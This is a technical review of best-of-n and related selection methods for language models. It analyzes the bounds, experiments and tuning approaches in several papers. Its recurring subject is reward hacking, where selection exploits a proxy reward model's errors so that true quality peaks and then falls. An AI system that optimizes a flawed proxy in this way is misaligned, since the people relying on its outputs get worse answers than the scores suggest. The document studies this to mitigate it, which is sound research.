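Their second result is that for any method that only samples and scores answers, some problem gives a regret of at least a constant times the smallest value of M × p + E_M over all M. The two bounds match up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible. They also prove that no method can get by with substantially fewer draws in the worst case. Too large an n still does harm, because the first term keeps growing.

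The two papers use different measures of success and error, so they do not contradict each other. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not, in general, limit regret in expected reward. A user who wants the occasional brilliant answer has reason to prefer the first analysis, and a developer whose product competes in pairwise comparisons, the second.

The bounds of Aminian and colleagues are bounds on win rate, although they are stated in terms of expected reward. An answer's true rank is its probability of beating an ordinary draw, so the average true rank is the win rate, as they note in their appendix. A well-tuned best-of-n is therefore already close to optimal on their own metric in the worst case, when the reward model's error is measured by p.

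### Soft best-of-n under the win-rate measure

Sriraman and Block mention soft best-of-n but prove nothing specifically about it. They describe prior approaches as provably suboptimal in their abstract, but the supporting theorem covers only the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues. For any factor c, they construct a problem on which that method, even with its best setting, has at least c times the regret of their own method.

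Their limit for all methods covers soft best-of-n, so soft best-of-n cannot do much better than a tuned best-of-n in the worst case. A short extension of their proof, not in the paper, shows that soft best-of-n need not do much worse. If no answer is more than R times as likely under a policy as under the reference policy, the policy's proxy and true win rates differ by at most R × p. When reward is measured by rank, R is n for best-of-n and β/(1 − exp(−β)) for the tilted policy.

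Suppose p is 0.001 and the comparator picks at random from the truly best 10% of answers, which gives it a true win rate of 0.95. It makes no answer more than 10 times as likely, so its proxy win rate is at least 0.94. No policy with that limit can have a proxy win rate above 0.95. Best-of-20 and the tilted policy with β = 20 both have proxy win rates of at least 0.95. The reward model's errors can lower each of these by at most 0.02, so their true win rates are at least 0.93, at most 0.02 below the comparator's.

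The same reasoning works for any M if n or β is set to 2M, and gives both methods the optimal rate without the logarithmic factor. With a finite pool, soft best-of-n has an additional error that shrinks like 1/n. This assumes the method weights answers by proxy rank, since R can be far larger with raw scores.

### A random pick from the top of the pool

To stop large pools from doing harm, Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-n that draws n answers, keeps the n/M with the highest scores (rounded up), and returns one of these at random. With n = 100 and M = 20, it picks at random from the top five. As n grows, the output approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the reference policy's answers, so no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as under the reference policy.

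They derive the rule from an optimization problem similar to the one behind the tilted policy, with E_M as the penalty in place of KL divergence. Its win-rate regret is at most a constant times

E_M + M × p + 1/n

Here n appears only in a term that shrinks as n grows, so a larger pool improves the guarantee. The bound also holds, with larger constants, when the comparison is with another policy, such as a stronger model, provided that no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. The last term then shrinks more slowly, like √(M/n).

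The variant also does well on expected true reward in the earlier example, where an answer at rank u has true reward u − u^10. With M at about 2.4, its expected true reward approaches 0.574, the ceiling for rules that favour higher ranks, as n grows. Picking at random from the top 2 of 5 draws gives 0.536, and picking from the top 5 of 12 gives 0.555, compared with 0.519 for best-of-n with the best fixed n.

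These figures depend on choosing M well, and the theorem provides no way to do that without knowing p and the comparator. With M = 100 in the same example, expected true reward approaches roughly 0.04 as the pool grows, about a tenth of its value for a single draw.

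## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Bounds give the worst case for a reward model with errors of a given size, but the typical case may be much milder. Khalaf and colleagues ran two experiments in which they could compute the true reward of every answer and trace how it changed with n, β or μ. In the first, they corrupted a reward model's scores to make the proxy, so they knew exactly where it was wrong. In the second, they trained small reward models on the preferences of an established one, which served as the true reward.

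### A proxy that fails only at the top

The first experiment uses a single prompt, a randomly chosen Reddit post in which a 23-year-old asks for advice on dating after an eight-year relationship. A model from the open Pythia family generated 60,000 summaries of the post. Khalaf and colleagues report that this model has 1.4 billion parameters, but the size in the released model's name is one billion. A second Pythia model, trained to score summaries, rated each one, and the experiment treats these ratings as the true reward.

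For most summaries the proxy reward equals the true reward. For the top 5, 10, 15 or 20%, the proxy reward is

a − b × true reward

with b positive, so that within this slice the better summaries get the lower proxy scores. The constants a and b keep the proxy scores within the original range. Both rewards are then converted to ranks between 0 and 1.

Khalaf and colleagues tested best-of-n for n up to 1,000, soft best-of-n for β up to 20 and Best-of-Poisson for μ up to 50. At each setting, they simulated 300 selections and counted how often the returned summary's true reward beat that of a random summary by at least 10%. They report this probability, which they call the calibrated reward, instead of the average true reward. If the 10% margin applies to ranks, the probability is the mean true rank divided by 1.1, so it cannot exceed 0.91.

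Under both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the proxy reward kept rising with the average pool size, while the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. The paper plots the peaks that HedgeTune found, for averages of up to 50 draws, but does not list their values. Soft best-of-n with a tuned β did better than best-of-n with the same n. When 5% of the summaries had corrupted scores, its gain over best-of-n was about 10% for n of about 50 or more. The damage grew as more scores were corrupted.

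### How the size of the bad slice moves the peak

A larger pool helps as long as its winner usually comes from below the bad slice, where the proxy ranks summaries correctly. A pool of n summaries has a 1 − (1−s)^n chance of containing at least one from a bad slice of size s. This chance reaches one half at about 14 draws when s = 5% and at about 3 when s = 20%, so the true reward peaks at a larger n when the bad slice is smaller.

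How far the peak moves also depends on how bad the slice is. The table gives the best n in two simple cases, calculated for this report rather than taken from the paper. In the mild case, the slice stays at the top of the proxy ranking but its internal order is reversed. In the severe case, true reward equals proxy rank up to the edge of the slice, then falls linearly to zero at the top.

| Share of answers in the slice | Chance that a pool of 10 contains one | Best n, mild case | Best n, severe case |
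|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 52 | 6 |
| 10% | 65% | 25 | 4 |
| 15% | 80% | 16 | 3 |
| 20% | 89% | 12 | 3 |

In the mild case, halving the slice roughly doubles the best n, and choosing too large an n lowers the mean true rank very little. With a 5% slice, it peaks at 0.963 and never falls below 0.95 afterwards, because the worst summary in the slice is better than 95% of all summaries. In the severe case, the expected true reward falls from 0.72 at n = 6 to 0.34 at n = 50.

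### What lies behind the 10% gain

The 10% figure compares tuned soft best-of-n with untuned best-of-n at the same n. In the severe case with a 5% slice, the advantage disappears when best-of-n also has its n tuned. The best tilted policy has an expected true reward of about 0.70, twice the value for best-of-50 but slightly less than that for best-of-6. Khalaf and colleagues report no percentage gain over best-of-n at its best n in this experiment.

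The size of the gain is also hard to reconcile with the published formula, which describes something close to the mild case. Under that formula, when the slice is 5%, the summary with the highest proxy reward is at about the 95th percentile of true reward. Best-of-n with a very large pool selects that summary, and even the best of all 60,000 summaries would rank only about 5% higher. True reward therefore could not collapse, and no method could beat best-of-n with a large pool by 10%. Either the experiment used a harsher corruption than the formula describes, or the 10% margin applies to something other than ranks.

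Sampling noise may account for part of the smallest gains, though it is too small to produce a gain of 40%. A probability of 0.8 estimated from 300 simulated selections has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Khalaf and colleagues tested 150 values of β. If all of them were equally good and the simulations were independent, the winner's curse would make the top-scoring value appear about 6 points better than it was. A 10% gain on 0.8 is 8 points. This matters if they picked β by its simulated result, and the paper does not explain how they guarded against it.

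No separate test set is described, so the same 60,000 summaries appear to have been used both to tune the setting and to measure its benefit. This is a minor problem for this one prompt, since 60,000 summaries are enough to estimate the true curve almost exactly. Using a single prompt is a bigger limitation, because the best setting can differ between prompts.

The experiment shows that a proxy can be exactly right about 95% of answers and still make large pools harmful, and that someone who knows the true rewards can find the pool size at which the harm begins. It gives no evidence about where real reward models go wrong, because Khalaf and colleagues chose where the proxy's errors would be.

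### Proxies trained on a gold model's preferences

In the second experiment, the errors arise from training. The reference policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on the AlpacaFarm dataset to follow instructions, but not trained on preferences. The true reward is the score from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. A public dataset from earlier work supplied 1,000 prompts with 12,600 answers each, all scored by AlpacaRM.

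To train a proxy, Khalaf and colleagues repeatedly drew two answers to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher AlpacaRM score as preferred. They made training sets of 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs. For each size, they trained proxies on clean labels and on labels with 25% random noise, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Four random seeds per combination gave 32 proxies, each a Pythia model with 44 million parameters. Every proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

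Randomly flipping labels weakens a proxy without biasing it towards any particular kind of answer. For pairs that are nearly even in quality, flipping a quarter of the labels loses about as much information as throwing away three quarters of the pairs. Real annotators also make systematic errors, such as preferring confident answers to correct ones, and random flips do not reproduce these.

### Four kinds of curve

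The paper plots expected true reward against average pool size, up to 50 draws in the main text and 40 in the appendix. It describes several patterns across the 32 proxies, not all of which produced a rise and a fall in true reward.

With best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell. The pattern appeared with clean labels at 10,000 and 20,000 training pairs, and was more pronounced with noisy labels and with smaller training sets. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β reached the same maximum and then stayed nearly flat as n grew.

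In some runs, true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was no selection (n = 1, μ = 0 or β = 0).

With 20,000 and 80,000 noisily labelled pairs, some curves fell or stayed flat over small and medium pools, then rose sharply. Khalaf and colleagues leave the cause of this late rise, or "reward grokking", to future work.

Some curves were still level or rising at 40 draws, the end of the plotted range, and may peak further out. Best-of-40 has a KL divergence of only 2.7 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues followed their curves to about 10. The stored answers would have allowed much larger pools with little extra computation.

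The peak settings for individual runs can be read only from the plotted curves, as no table lists n, μ or β. The main text shows a selection of the noisy runs, and the appendix shows all four seeds for each combination. Expected true reward is on AlpacaRM's own scale, and the plots for the eight combinations cover roughly −0.03 to 0.20.

### Why some proxies were worse than useless

The immediate losses are the strangest result because they require true reward to covary negatively with proxy rank. Selecting with a proxy that scored answers at random would leave the average true reward unchanged. A proxy that causes an immediate loss must therefore systematically favor answers with lower true reward, even though its training labels came from the true reward.

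Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on little data may give a deceptive gain at small n, while one trained on more data may show its errors early. The plots fit the second half of this suggestion. The plotted values run from about 0.06 to 0.20 with 10,000 clean pairs, and from about −0.03 to 0.15 with 80,000. But the suggestion describes this pattern more than it explains it. More labels from the true reward should normally make a proxy better, as Aouad and colleagues found with much larger models. A shortage of data or capacity would push a small model towards random scores, not reversed ones, so a fault in training or scoring is another possibility. Anyone using these runs as evidence about ordinary reward models would need to rule that out first.

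They do show why a developer should include "no selection" among the options. A search for a peak that starts at n = 10 could miss that a single draw was better than anything in its range. The late rises can also make HedgeTune return a trough instead of a peak.

### Tuned soft best-of-n matches tuned best-of-n

The second experiment allows a fairer comparison than the first because its plots show the whole best-of-n curve, including its peak. Khalaf and colleagues report that tuned soft best-of-n reaches the same maximum as best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. They do not report that it goes higher. A developer who has tuned n would gain little or nothing from adding β, and using soft best-of-n with a large n would mean generating more answers for the same quality.

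The remaining advantage of soft best-of-n is protection against an oversized pool, which could be useful where another part of a system sets n. With a fixed β, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as n grows, so its curves stay flat.

Khalaf and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that an ordinary search over settings can find a good one even when a developer has only preference data. The experiment does not fully show this, because each point on their curves is an average of AlpacaRM scores, and a developer with only comparisons between pairs of answers could not draw the same curve directly.

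The paper again describes no split between tuning and test prompts. With one parameter to choose and 800 prompts, the resulting bias is probably small. The paper also doesn't say whether the 800 scored prompts overlap with those used to train the proxies, which is a more serious gap. Even 80,000 training pairs would cover only about 1% of the answers in the dataset, so few of the scored answers would have been in the training data. But the prompts could have been, and a proxy may rank answers to prompts it was trained on more accurately than answers to new ones. If so, the peak would come earlier in actual use, where prompts are new.

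### AlpacaRM is also a proxy

The experiment treats AlpacaRM's scores as the true reward, but AlpacaRM was trained on human preferences and makes errors of its own. If it overrates long answers, for example, the small proxies trained on its labels learn to overrate them too. Best-of-n then returns longer answers, and the measured true reward rises even if people like those answers less. The experiment detects only the errors that a proxy adds to AlpacaRM's, so the measured reward may peak at a different point than human ratings would.

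Khalaf and colleagues call this a "realistic RLHF setup" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in their conference slides. The procedure is realistic because the proxies learn from noisy comparisons, as production reward models do, but the models are tiny by current standards, and each proxy is only about one thirtieth the size of the model whose answers it scores. A larger reward model might fail only in much larger pools, or on different kinds of answers. The slides also report tests with an 8-billion-parameter proxy on benchmarks where an answer key supplies the true reward.

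## Experiments scored by answer keys and judge models

An answer key avoids the problem of using one reward model to check another, because a wrong answer counts as wrong whatever score a reward model gives it. For questions without a fixed answer, researchers often use a strong language model as a judge, which brings back part of the problem.

### Benchmarks with answer keys

The published version of the paper by Khalaf and colleagues reports gains from tuning on mathematics and reasoning as well as on human preferences. Their conference slides plot accuracy against the number of samples for four pairs of benchmark and reward model:

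| Benchmark | Type of question | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, four options | Skywork (8 billion parameters) |
| MMLU Pro | Many academic subjects, up to ten options | Offset Bias (8 billion) |
| MMLU Pro | Many academic subjects, up to ten options | InternLM-2 (1.8 billion) |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | InternLM-2 (1.8 billion) |

According to an online summary of the paper by Khalaf and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, two small models from 2024, generated the answers.

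Khalaf and colleagues report that reward hacking occurs on benchmarks such as MMLU Pro and GPQA, even with 8-billion-parameter reward models, and that hedging reduces it. The slides support the claim that accuracy can fall, but they don't show how far, because they omit the accuracies and the peak settings.

The main new evidence is the size of the reward models, which were built for general use and are up to 180 times as large as the proxies trained on AlpacaRM's labels. The result also fits the GSM8K data from Schweisthal and colleagues, in which the weaker of two reward models eventually lowered accuracy for all three language models.

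The slides also claim a better trade-off between reward and distortion, meaning more accuracy for a given KL divergence. Past the peak, a larger pool moves the answers further from the reference policy and makes them worse, so stopping at the peak gives both higher accuracy and lower divergence. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the same advantage. Khalaf and colleagues use "hedging" to mean choosing n, β or μ to avoid selecting too hard, so a gain from hedging is not necessarily a gain from soft selection.

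### How accuracy can rise and fall back

An answer key marks each answer right or wrong. With a very large pool, best-of-n returns the top-scoring answer that the model can write, so it solves each problem either almost every time or almost never. Benchmark accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems whose top-scoring answer is right.

An invented benchmark shows how this can produce a peak. The language model answers every problem correctly 60% of the time, but the problems are of two kinds:

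- On 60% of the problems, the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one. Best-of-n fails only if all n answers are wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.4^n.
- On the other 40%, one answer in twenty is a persuasive wrong answer that gets the top score, and the reward model scores the rest at random. Best-of-n succeeds only if the pool contains no persuasive wrong answer and the answer it picks from the rest is right, so its accuracy is 0.95^n × 0.6/0.95.

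| n | Well-scored problems | Badly scored problems | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 57.0% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 51.4% | 79.0% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 27.8% | 71.1% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.4% | 60.9% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

At n = 256, best-of-n has the same accuracy as a single draw, but its errors are concentrated on fewer problems. A single draw can be wrong on any problem, whereas best-of-256 is always right on 60% of them and almost always wrong on the rest. Asking again would not help a user with one of these badly scored problems.

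The best n depends on the mix of problems. If only 10% were badly scored, it would be 6 instead of 4. A setting tuned on one benchmark can therefore be wrong for another, even with the same language model and reward model.

With a large pool and ranks as scores, the accuracy of soft best-of-n peaks at 77.2% when β is about 5.8. That is 17 percentage points above best-of-256, but 2 points below best-of-4.

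### A safety test scored by a judge

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n on safety, where no answer key exists. They used Olmo-2 1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, to answer prompts from Attaq, a set of questions written to provoke harmful answers. In separate runs, they selected among the answers with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM (8 billion parameters), and a weaker one, Beaver (7 billion). The true reward was a normalized harmlessness score from a language model judge.

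The pools ranged from 1 to 256 answers, and the weights used ranks instead of raw scores. Aminian and colleagues tried β from 0 to 256 with ArmoRM and from 0 to 128 with Beaver, and also ran ordinary best-of-n.

With the Beaver reward model, best-of-n became less harmless at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline. The effect was small. The plot's vertical axis runs from about 0.48 to 0.52, so the curves differ by at most about 0.04 at any pool size. For ArmoRM, the axis runs from about 0.50 to 0.85, and the paper reports no such decline. An appendix adds a reward model of intermediate quality.

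The two plots should start from the same score, because at n = 1 there is only one candidate to select. If both use the same normalization, that score is about 0.5, and selecting with ArmoRM raised it by as much as 0.35. Replacing the weak reward model with the strong one therefore mattered far more than any choice of β with the weak one. Schweisthal and colleagues' results on GSM8K also support this conclusion.

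A starting score of 0.5 would also make sense if the normalized score is a rank, like the true reward in the paper's theory. The score would then be the chance of beating an ordinary answer from Olmo, so 0.48 would mean losing 52 times in 100. Best-of-n with a perfect reward model would reach 0.85 with about six answers. By this measure, ArmoRM was strong but far from perfect on these prompts.

A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between curves could be partly noise. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.009. Comparing methods on the same pools removes some of that error, because methods that return the same answer get the same score. The general pattern in the Beaver plot is still better evidence than the order of any two nearby curves.

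### Why Beaver may have failed

Beaver comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. Aminian and colleagues describe their proxy as the Beaver reward model, so it was probably the one for helpfulness.

That would explain the result without any subtle failure at the top of the ranking. When a prompt asks for something dangerous, a detailed and useful reply can be the most harmful one. A helpfulness score then partly conflicts with the judge's harmlessness score, and strong selection favours the wrong quality. The test is still relevant because developers do optimize one goal and neglect another. But it is less informative about a reward model that measures the right quality with some errors, which is the case most of the theory addresses.

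The remedy also depends on what is wrong with the reward model. If it measures the wrong quality, the developer should add a score for harm, since a lower β would only make the selection less harmful. If it measures the right quality but overrates a few rare answers, a smaller n or β can keep most of the benefit.

### Translating β into a pool size

Aminian and colleagues compare soft best-of-n with best-of-n at the same n, but not with best-of-n at the n that gives the highest harmlessness score. Because they used ranks, a short calculation gives the probable result of that second comparison.

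For β above about 5, the tilted policy has a mean proxy rank close to 1 − 1/β. Best-of-n has a mean rank of 1 − 1/(n+1), which equals 1 − 1/β when n = β − 1. At the settings below, soft best-of-256 is close to the tilted policy, so it selects about as strongly as best-of-n with the pool size in the last column. The middle column assumes that the 256 answers in the pool also supplied the ranks.

| β | Chance that soft best-of-256 returns the top-scoring answer | Best-of-n of about equal strength |
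|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9% | n = 2 |
| 8 | 3% | n = 7 |
| 64 | 22% | n = 63 |
| 100 | 32% | n = 99 |
| 128 | 39% | n = 127 |

The tilted policy at β = 8 and best-of-7 match in more than their averages. For any group of answers defined by rank, their chances of returning an answer from that group differ by at most about four percentage points. If the judge's average score varied by 0.1 across Beaver's ranks, the two policies' expected scores would therefore differ by at most about 0.004.

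The finding that soft best-of-256 at β = 8 beats best-of-256 is therefore nearly the same as finding that best-of-7 beats best-of-256. Best-of-7 needs 249 fewer answers. The experiment gives no evidence that smoothing would help someone who can use a smaller pool.

The slides for the benchmark study also do not report that soft best-of-n beats best-of-n at its peak. Khalaf and colleagues tuned best-of-n as well as the randomized methods, so the plots include the data for a fair comparison. The comparison is unnecessary for best-of-Poisson, which can never beat best-of-n with the best fixed n.

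The two studies agree that with some reward models, large pools are harmful on real tasks, and that weaker selection limits the harm. Neither shows that this benefit requires randomness.

### What a key or a judge can miss

Answer keys are useful because their errors are unrelated to a reward model's biases. A reward model may give higher scores to long or confident answers, but scoring with a key depends only on the final answer. A clear fall in accuracy as n grows is therefore hard to attribute to errors in the key.

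A correct final answer can be a lucky guess. If a model knows the answers to 40% of GPQA's questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest, it scores 55%, and 27% of its correct answers are guesses. A reward model that gives one of these guesses a low score for its bad reasoning then appears to have made a mistake. Scoring by answer key also covers only the final answer, so accuracy can rise while explanations get worse. Answer keys exist only for questions with checkable answers, which excludes most advice, most writing and prompts like those in Attaq.

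A judge can score any of these, but it is itself a proxy. How much its errors matter depends on which answers they fall on. Suppose the judge calls a harmful answer harmless with probability a, and a harmless one harmful with probability b, regardless of anything else about the answer. If a share h of the returned answers is truly harmless, the judge reports

a + (1 − a − b) × h

When a and b are both 0.1, a true change of 5 percentage points looks like a change of 4. The curve flattens, but its peak stays at the same n. Such errors would make the decline with Beaver look smaller than it was.

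Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are worse. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful but so polite that the reward model ranks them highest and the judge passes them, best-of-50 returns one of them 64% of the time. Because the judge counts these answers as harmless, the reported harmlessness is at least 64%. As n grows, measured harmlessness can keep rising long after true harmlessness has started to fall.

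A decline in a judge's scores is thus more informative than no decline. The rise with ArmoRM is large enough that it is probably mostly real, but the judge's scores alone cannot show how much of it comes from preferences that ArmoRM and the judge share. To find out, people would have to rate a sample of the answers from large pools, where shared errors accumulate.

### Drafts from a smaller model

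In both experiments, every answer comes from the model whose output the method is meant to improve. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, study a version of soft best-of-n that, as Aminian and colleagues describe it, adds speculative samples, or drafts, from a small auxiliary model.

The possible saving comes from a large model's ability to check a small model's draft much faster than it could write its own. Writing an answer takes one pass through the model for every token, but computing the probability of a finished answer takes a single pass, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once.

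Simply running soft best-of-n on the drafts would approach the small model's tilted policy. To approach the large model's, importance sampling requires a correction to each draft's weight:

exp(β × reward) × (probability under the large model / probability under the small model)

The ratio gives more weight to answers that the small model produces too rarely and less to those it produces too often. It has the same effect as adding 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio to the reward.

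For example, suppose the large model is right 50% of the time and the small one 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At β = 2, the large model's tilted policy is right 88% of the time. Without the correction, soft best-of-n on a large pool of drafts is right 65% of the time. With the correction, a right draft has weight 18.5 and a wrong one 0.625, and accuracy approaches 88% as the pool grows.

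The correction makes the weights more uneven, so more draws are needed. The bound on the distance from the tilted policy depends on CV²/n, where CV² measures how much the weights vary. In this example CV² is 0.58 for the large model's own answers and 2.90 for the corrected drafts, so the same guarantee takes five times as many drafts. Using drafts saves money only if producing, checking and scoring one costs less than a fifth as much as producing and scoring an answer from the large model. Saving money gets harder as the two models differ more, and weighting cannot recover a right answer that the small model never produces.

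Drafts also leave the reward model's errors in place, so β still needs tuning against some measure of true reward.

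## Studies of tuning from few labels

Tuning n, β or μ requires answers labeled with their true rewards, and these labels can cost far more than the answers. Labels are almost free when a program can check any number of attempts against one reference answer, but human raters have to judge each answer separately. Three papers from 2026 try to improve selection with a small set of labels, one label per prompt, or almost no labels.

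### What HedgeTune's calibration requires

HedgeTune's one-time calibration needs a true reward for every answer it uses. In the AlpacaRM experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had about 10 million true rewards available only because a reward model supplied them.

The chosen setting then applies to every prompt, so it is a compromise. In the invented benchmark of well-scored and badly scored problems, best-of-4 was the best single setting, with 79% accuracy. A developer who could tell the two kinds of problem apart would reach 84% by using a large pool on the well-scored ones and a single draw on the others.

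The chosen setting can become harmful if the mix of prompts changes after calibration. If the share of badly scored prompts rises from 40% to 90%, best-of-4 gets 56% of problems right, while a single draw would get 60%. The two do equally well when that share is about 81%.

A new language model can have the same effect. In the GSM8K results of Schweisthal and colleagues, best-of-256 with the OASST reward model helped Gemma but hurt Qwen, so a developer who upgraded from Gemma to Qwen and kept the old n would turn a gain into a loss. After an upgrade to the reward model, the old n may instead be too small.

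### SLOP: tuning the score as well as the strength

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino extend soft best-of-n in two ways. The first is a temperature on the reference policy. Their target gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability)^α × exp(β × reward)

At α = 1 this is the tilted policy. A larger α favours answers that are more probable under the language model, and α = 0 ignores those probabilities. Both α and β can be negative, so if a reward model is usually wrong, its high scores can count against an answer.

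The second extension replaces the single reward with scores from several models. Let s_1 be the log-probability of an answer under the reference policy, and let s_2 to s_m be scores from other models, which can be reward models or language models. Each model has a weight ω. The program draws n answers from the reference policy and returns one at random, with probability proportional to

exp(ω_1 s_1 + ω_2 s_2 + … + ω_m s_m − s_1)

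The final term is there because the reference policy already influenced the candidate pool by generating it. The authors call this a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. Unlike the weights in an ordinary opinion pool, these need not be positive or sum to one.

Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on GSM8K using 200 test-set questions with reference answers. They sampled up to 200 answers to each question, marked them right or wrong, and scored them with every model. They set all the weights to 1, then adjusted them 500 times to raise the rule's average chance of returning a correct answer across the 200 questions, with a small penalty on large weights.

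Each adjustment follows a slope, which is the covariance between true reward and a model's score within each pool. With one reward model and α fixed at 1, this is the correct slope for soft best-of-n from the appendix of Khalaf and colleagues. Wang and colleagues therefore describe HedgeTune as essentially the special case with α = 1 and β at least 0.

The 200 reference answers supplied up to 40,000 labels. For a task without an answer key, the same calibration could require 40,000 human ratings.

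### SLOP's results

The GSM8K experiment pools four small language models and uses no trained reward model. Each model's score for an answer is the average log-probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. Averaging prevents a bias towards short answers, but it also means the rule no longer approaches the pooled distribution in the theory, which requires the full log-probability of the reference policy.

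The table gives accuracy on the 1,119 questions not used for calibration, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers. The best-of-n column shows the best of five versions, which select by one model's score or by the sum of all four. "Top SLOP score" means returning the answer with the highest weighted score instead of drawing at random.

| Reference policy | Single draw | Best-of-n | SLOP, random | Top SLOP score |
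|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

The randomized rule beats best-of-n by a point or less on three models and loses on the fourth. If two methods differ in correctness on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so these gaps could be noise. Returning the answer with the top SLOP score does better than the random draw in every row. That version is best-of-n with a better score, so the gain comes from combining the models rather than from randomness.

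The tuned combination relies mostly on the strongest model. When Gemma writes the answers, the tuned weight is 33.9 for Phi-3.5 and about zero for Gemma itself. At that weight, an answer whose average log-probability under Phi is 0.1 higher is 30 times as likely to be returned. But a single answer written by Phi is right 81.5% of the time, well above the accuracy that selection reaches with the other three models' answers. A developer who can run Phi as a scorer would therefore usually get better results by having it write the answer.

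The visual experiment uses ScienceQA, multiple-choice questions with two to five options. Wang and colleagues paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, with an artificial reward model that picks the right option at a chosen rate. They tuned α and β on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. With so few options, they could compute the target distribution exactly instead of sampling a pool of n answers. The closest equivalent to best-of-n is always taking the reward model's top choice, as best-of-n would if its pool contained every option. That strategy is exactly as accurate as the reward model, so it does badly when the reward model is poor.

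LLaVA alone scored 63.4%, or 66.1% when it always gave its most likely option. The tuned combination generally did better than either LLaVA or the reward model alone. When the reward model's accuracy was 40% or lower, roughly the level of guessing, the HedgeTune-like version set β to zero and used LLaVA alone. The unrestricted version made β negative and gained from the reward model's mistakes. On a question with two options, for instance, if a reward model is right 20% of the time, the option it rejects is right 80% of the time. Results were similar with two other vision models. The reward model's errors were artificial and occurred at a fixed rate. A negative β would be riskier with a real reward model that is wrong about some kinds of question and right about others.

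### Why correlated errors limit a pool of models

Adding models to the pool helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues show this with two-option questions. Each model's log-odds for the right answer follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and any two models have correlation η. With m equally weighted models, choosing the option that the pool favours is right with probability

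Φ( √( m / (σ² × (1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 2, one model is right 69% of the time. Four independent models reach 84%, and sixteen reach 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 74%, and no number of models gets past 76%.

When models differ in quality, the best weights in this setting are the inverse covariance matrix of the scores times the vector of their means. A model with informative scores can then get a negative weight, because subtracting its scores cancels an error it shares with a better model. This may be why some of the tuned GSM8K weights are negative.

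Computing the weights from this formula instead of searching for them worked about as well for Qwen3 (76.2%) but failed for Gemma, where accuracy was 43.4%, slightly below a single draw. Gemma's covariance matrix was close to having no inverse, so small errors in estimating it produced large errors in the weights. The formula doesn't save labels either, because estimating the means and covariances requires knowing which answers are right.

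### BoN-DR: one label per prompt

Companies often have a log in which each prompt has one answer and one rating. In October 2026, Schweisthal and colleagues proposed an estimator, BoN-DR, that uses such a log to predict how well best-of-n would do at each n. It works in four steps:

1. For each logged prompt, draw M more answers from the same language model and score them with the reward model. These need no labels.
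2. Use a separate predictor to guess the true reward of every answer in the pool.
3. For each n, average the predicted true reward of the winner over every possible set of n answers from the pool.
4. Correct the average with the logged rating.

Changing n in step 3 requires neither new answers nor a list of the possible sets. If L answers in the pool score below a given answer and none tie with it, that answer wins in C(L+1, n) − C(L, n) of the C(M+1, n) possible sets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

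The correction in step 4 is the logged answer's actual reward minus its predicted reward, multiplied by how much more often best-of-n returns that answer than a single draw does. For an answer at proxy rank u, this factor is n × u^(n−1), the density from the first section. Suppose the logged answer has rank 0.9, a predicted reward of 0.6 and an actual reward of 1. At n = 4 the factor is 2.9, so the correction adds 1.17 to that prompt's estimate. Individual corrections vary widely, but on average they exactly cancel the predictor's errors.

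Estimators of this type are called doubly robust because they are usually right if either the predictor or the factor is right. Here the unlabelled answers give an unbiased estimate of the factor, so the result is unbiased however bad the predictor is, and a good predictor makes the result less noisy.

### How accurate BoN-DR is

The GSM8K test used one revealed label for each of 3,973 questions, plus labels on 3,500 other questions to fit the predictor. HedgeTune would need labels for all 512 stored answers to each of the 3,973 questions, or about 2 million labels. The saving follows from the design, and the paper does not compare the two methods with the same number of labels.

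The drawback is noise at large n, because best-of-n would return few of the logged answers. At n = 256, only answers in roughly the top 2% have a factor above one. With k labels, the effective number is about 2k/n, which predicts 31 here, compared with a measured value of about 25. Keeping 100 effective labels at n = 256 would take about 12,800 prompts.

At n = 256, BoN-DR's typical error was between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on the models. With errors that large, it cannot detect the 1.5-point loss for Qwen with OASST. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time. Using the corrections without a predictor gave better-calibrated intervals but errors of 16 to 20 points.

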